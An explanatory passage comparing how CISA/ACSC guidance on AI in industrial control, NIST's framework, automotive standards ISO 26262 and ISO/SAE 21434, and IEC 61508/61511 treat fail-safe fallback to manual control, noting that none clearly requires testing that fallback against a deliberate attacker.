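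The guidance on industrial control comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and partners in several other countries. It asks operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when it should. It also says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. It recommends that operators regularly attack their AI functions to find weaknesses and include AI failures in their safety procedures, but it doesn't specifically ask them to attack the mechanism that switches back to manual control. It also recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the network, which would remove some of the paths an attack graph might contain.

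NIST, the US standards institute, asks developers in its framework to demonstrate that a system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework lists security and resilience separately, so a developer could complete both evaluations without testing whether the system still fails safely when an attacker is trying to prevent it.

Carmakers have a similar division between ISO 26262, which covers safety, and ISO/SAE 21434, which covers security. Dantas and Nigam explain that safety goals under ISO 26262 can require a function to be fail-silent, fail-safe or fail-operational. A fail-silent function shuts down when it fails, so its wrong outputs can't spread. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers look for paths an attacker could take and rate each one's feasibility and the damage it could do. The security standard also encourages safety and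 security teams to tell each other about hazards, threats and conflicting requirements. Whether anyone tests the fallback by attacking it then depends on whether the teams identify it as a target.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, calls for an analysis of security threats where an attack is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. Plants that follow IEC 61511 also set out in advance what operators must do after each fault. Podder and colleagues based their event trees on such procedures, one of which included the step that connected the workstation.
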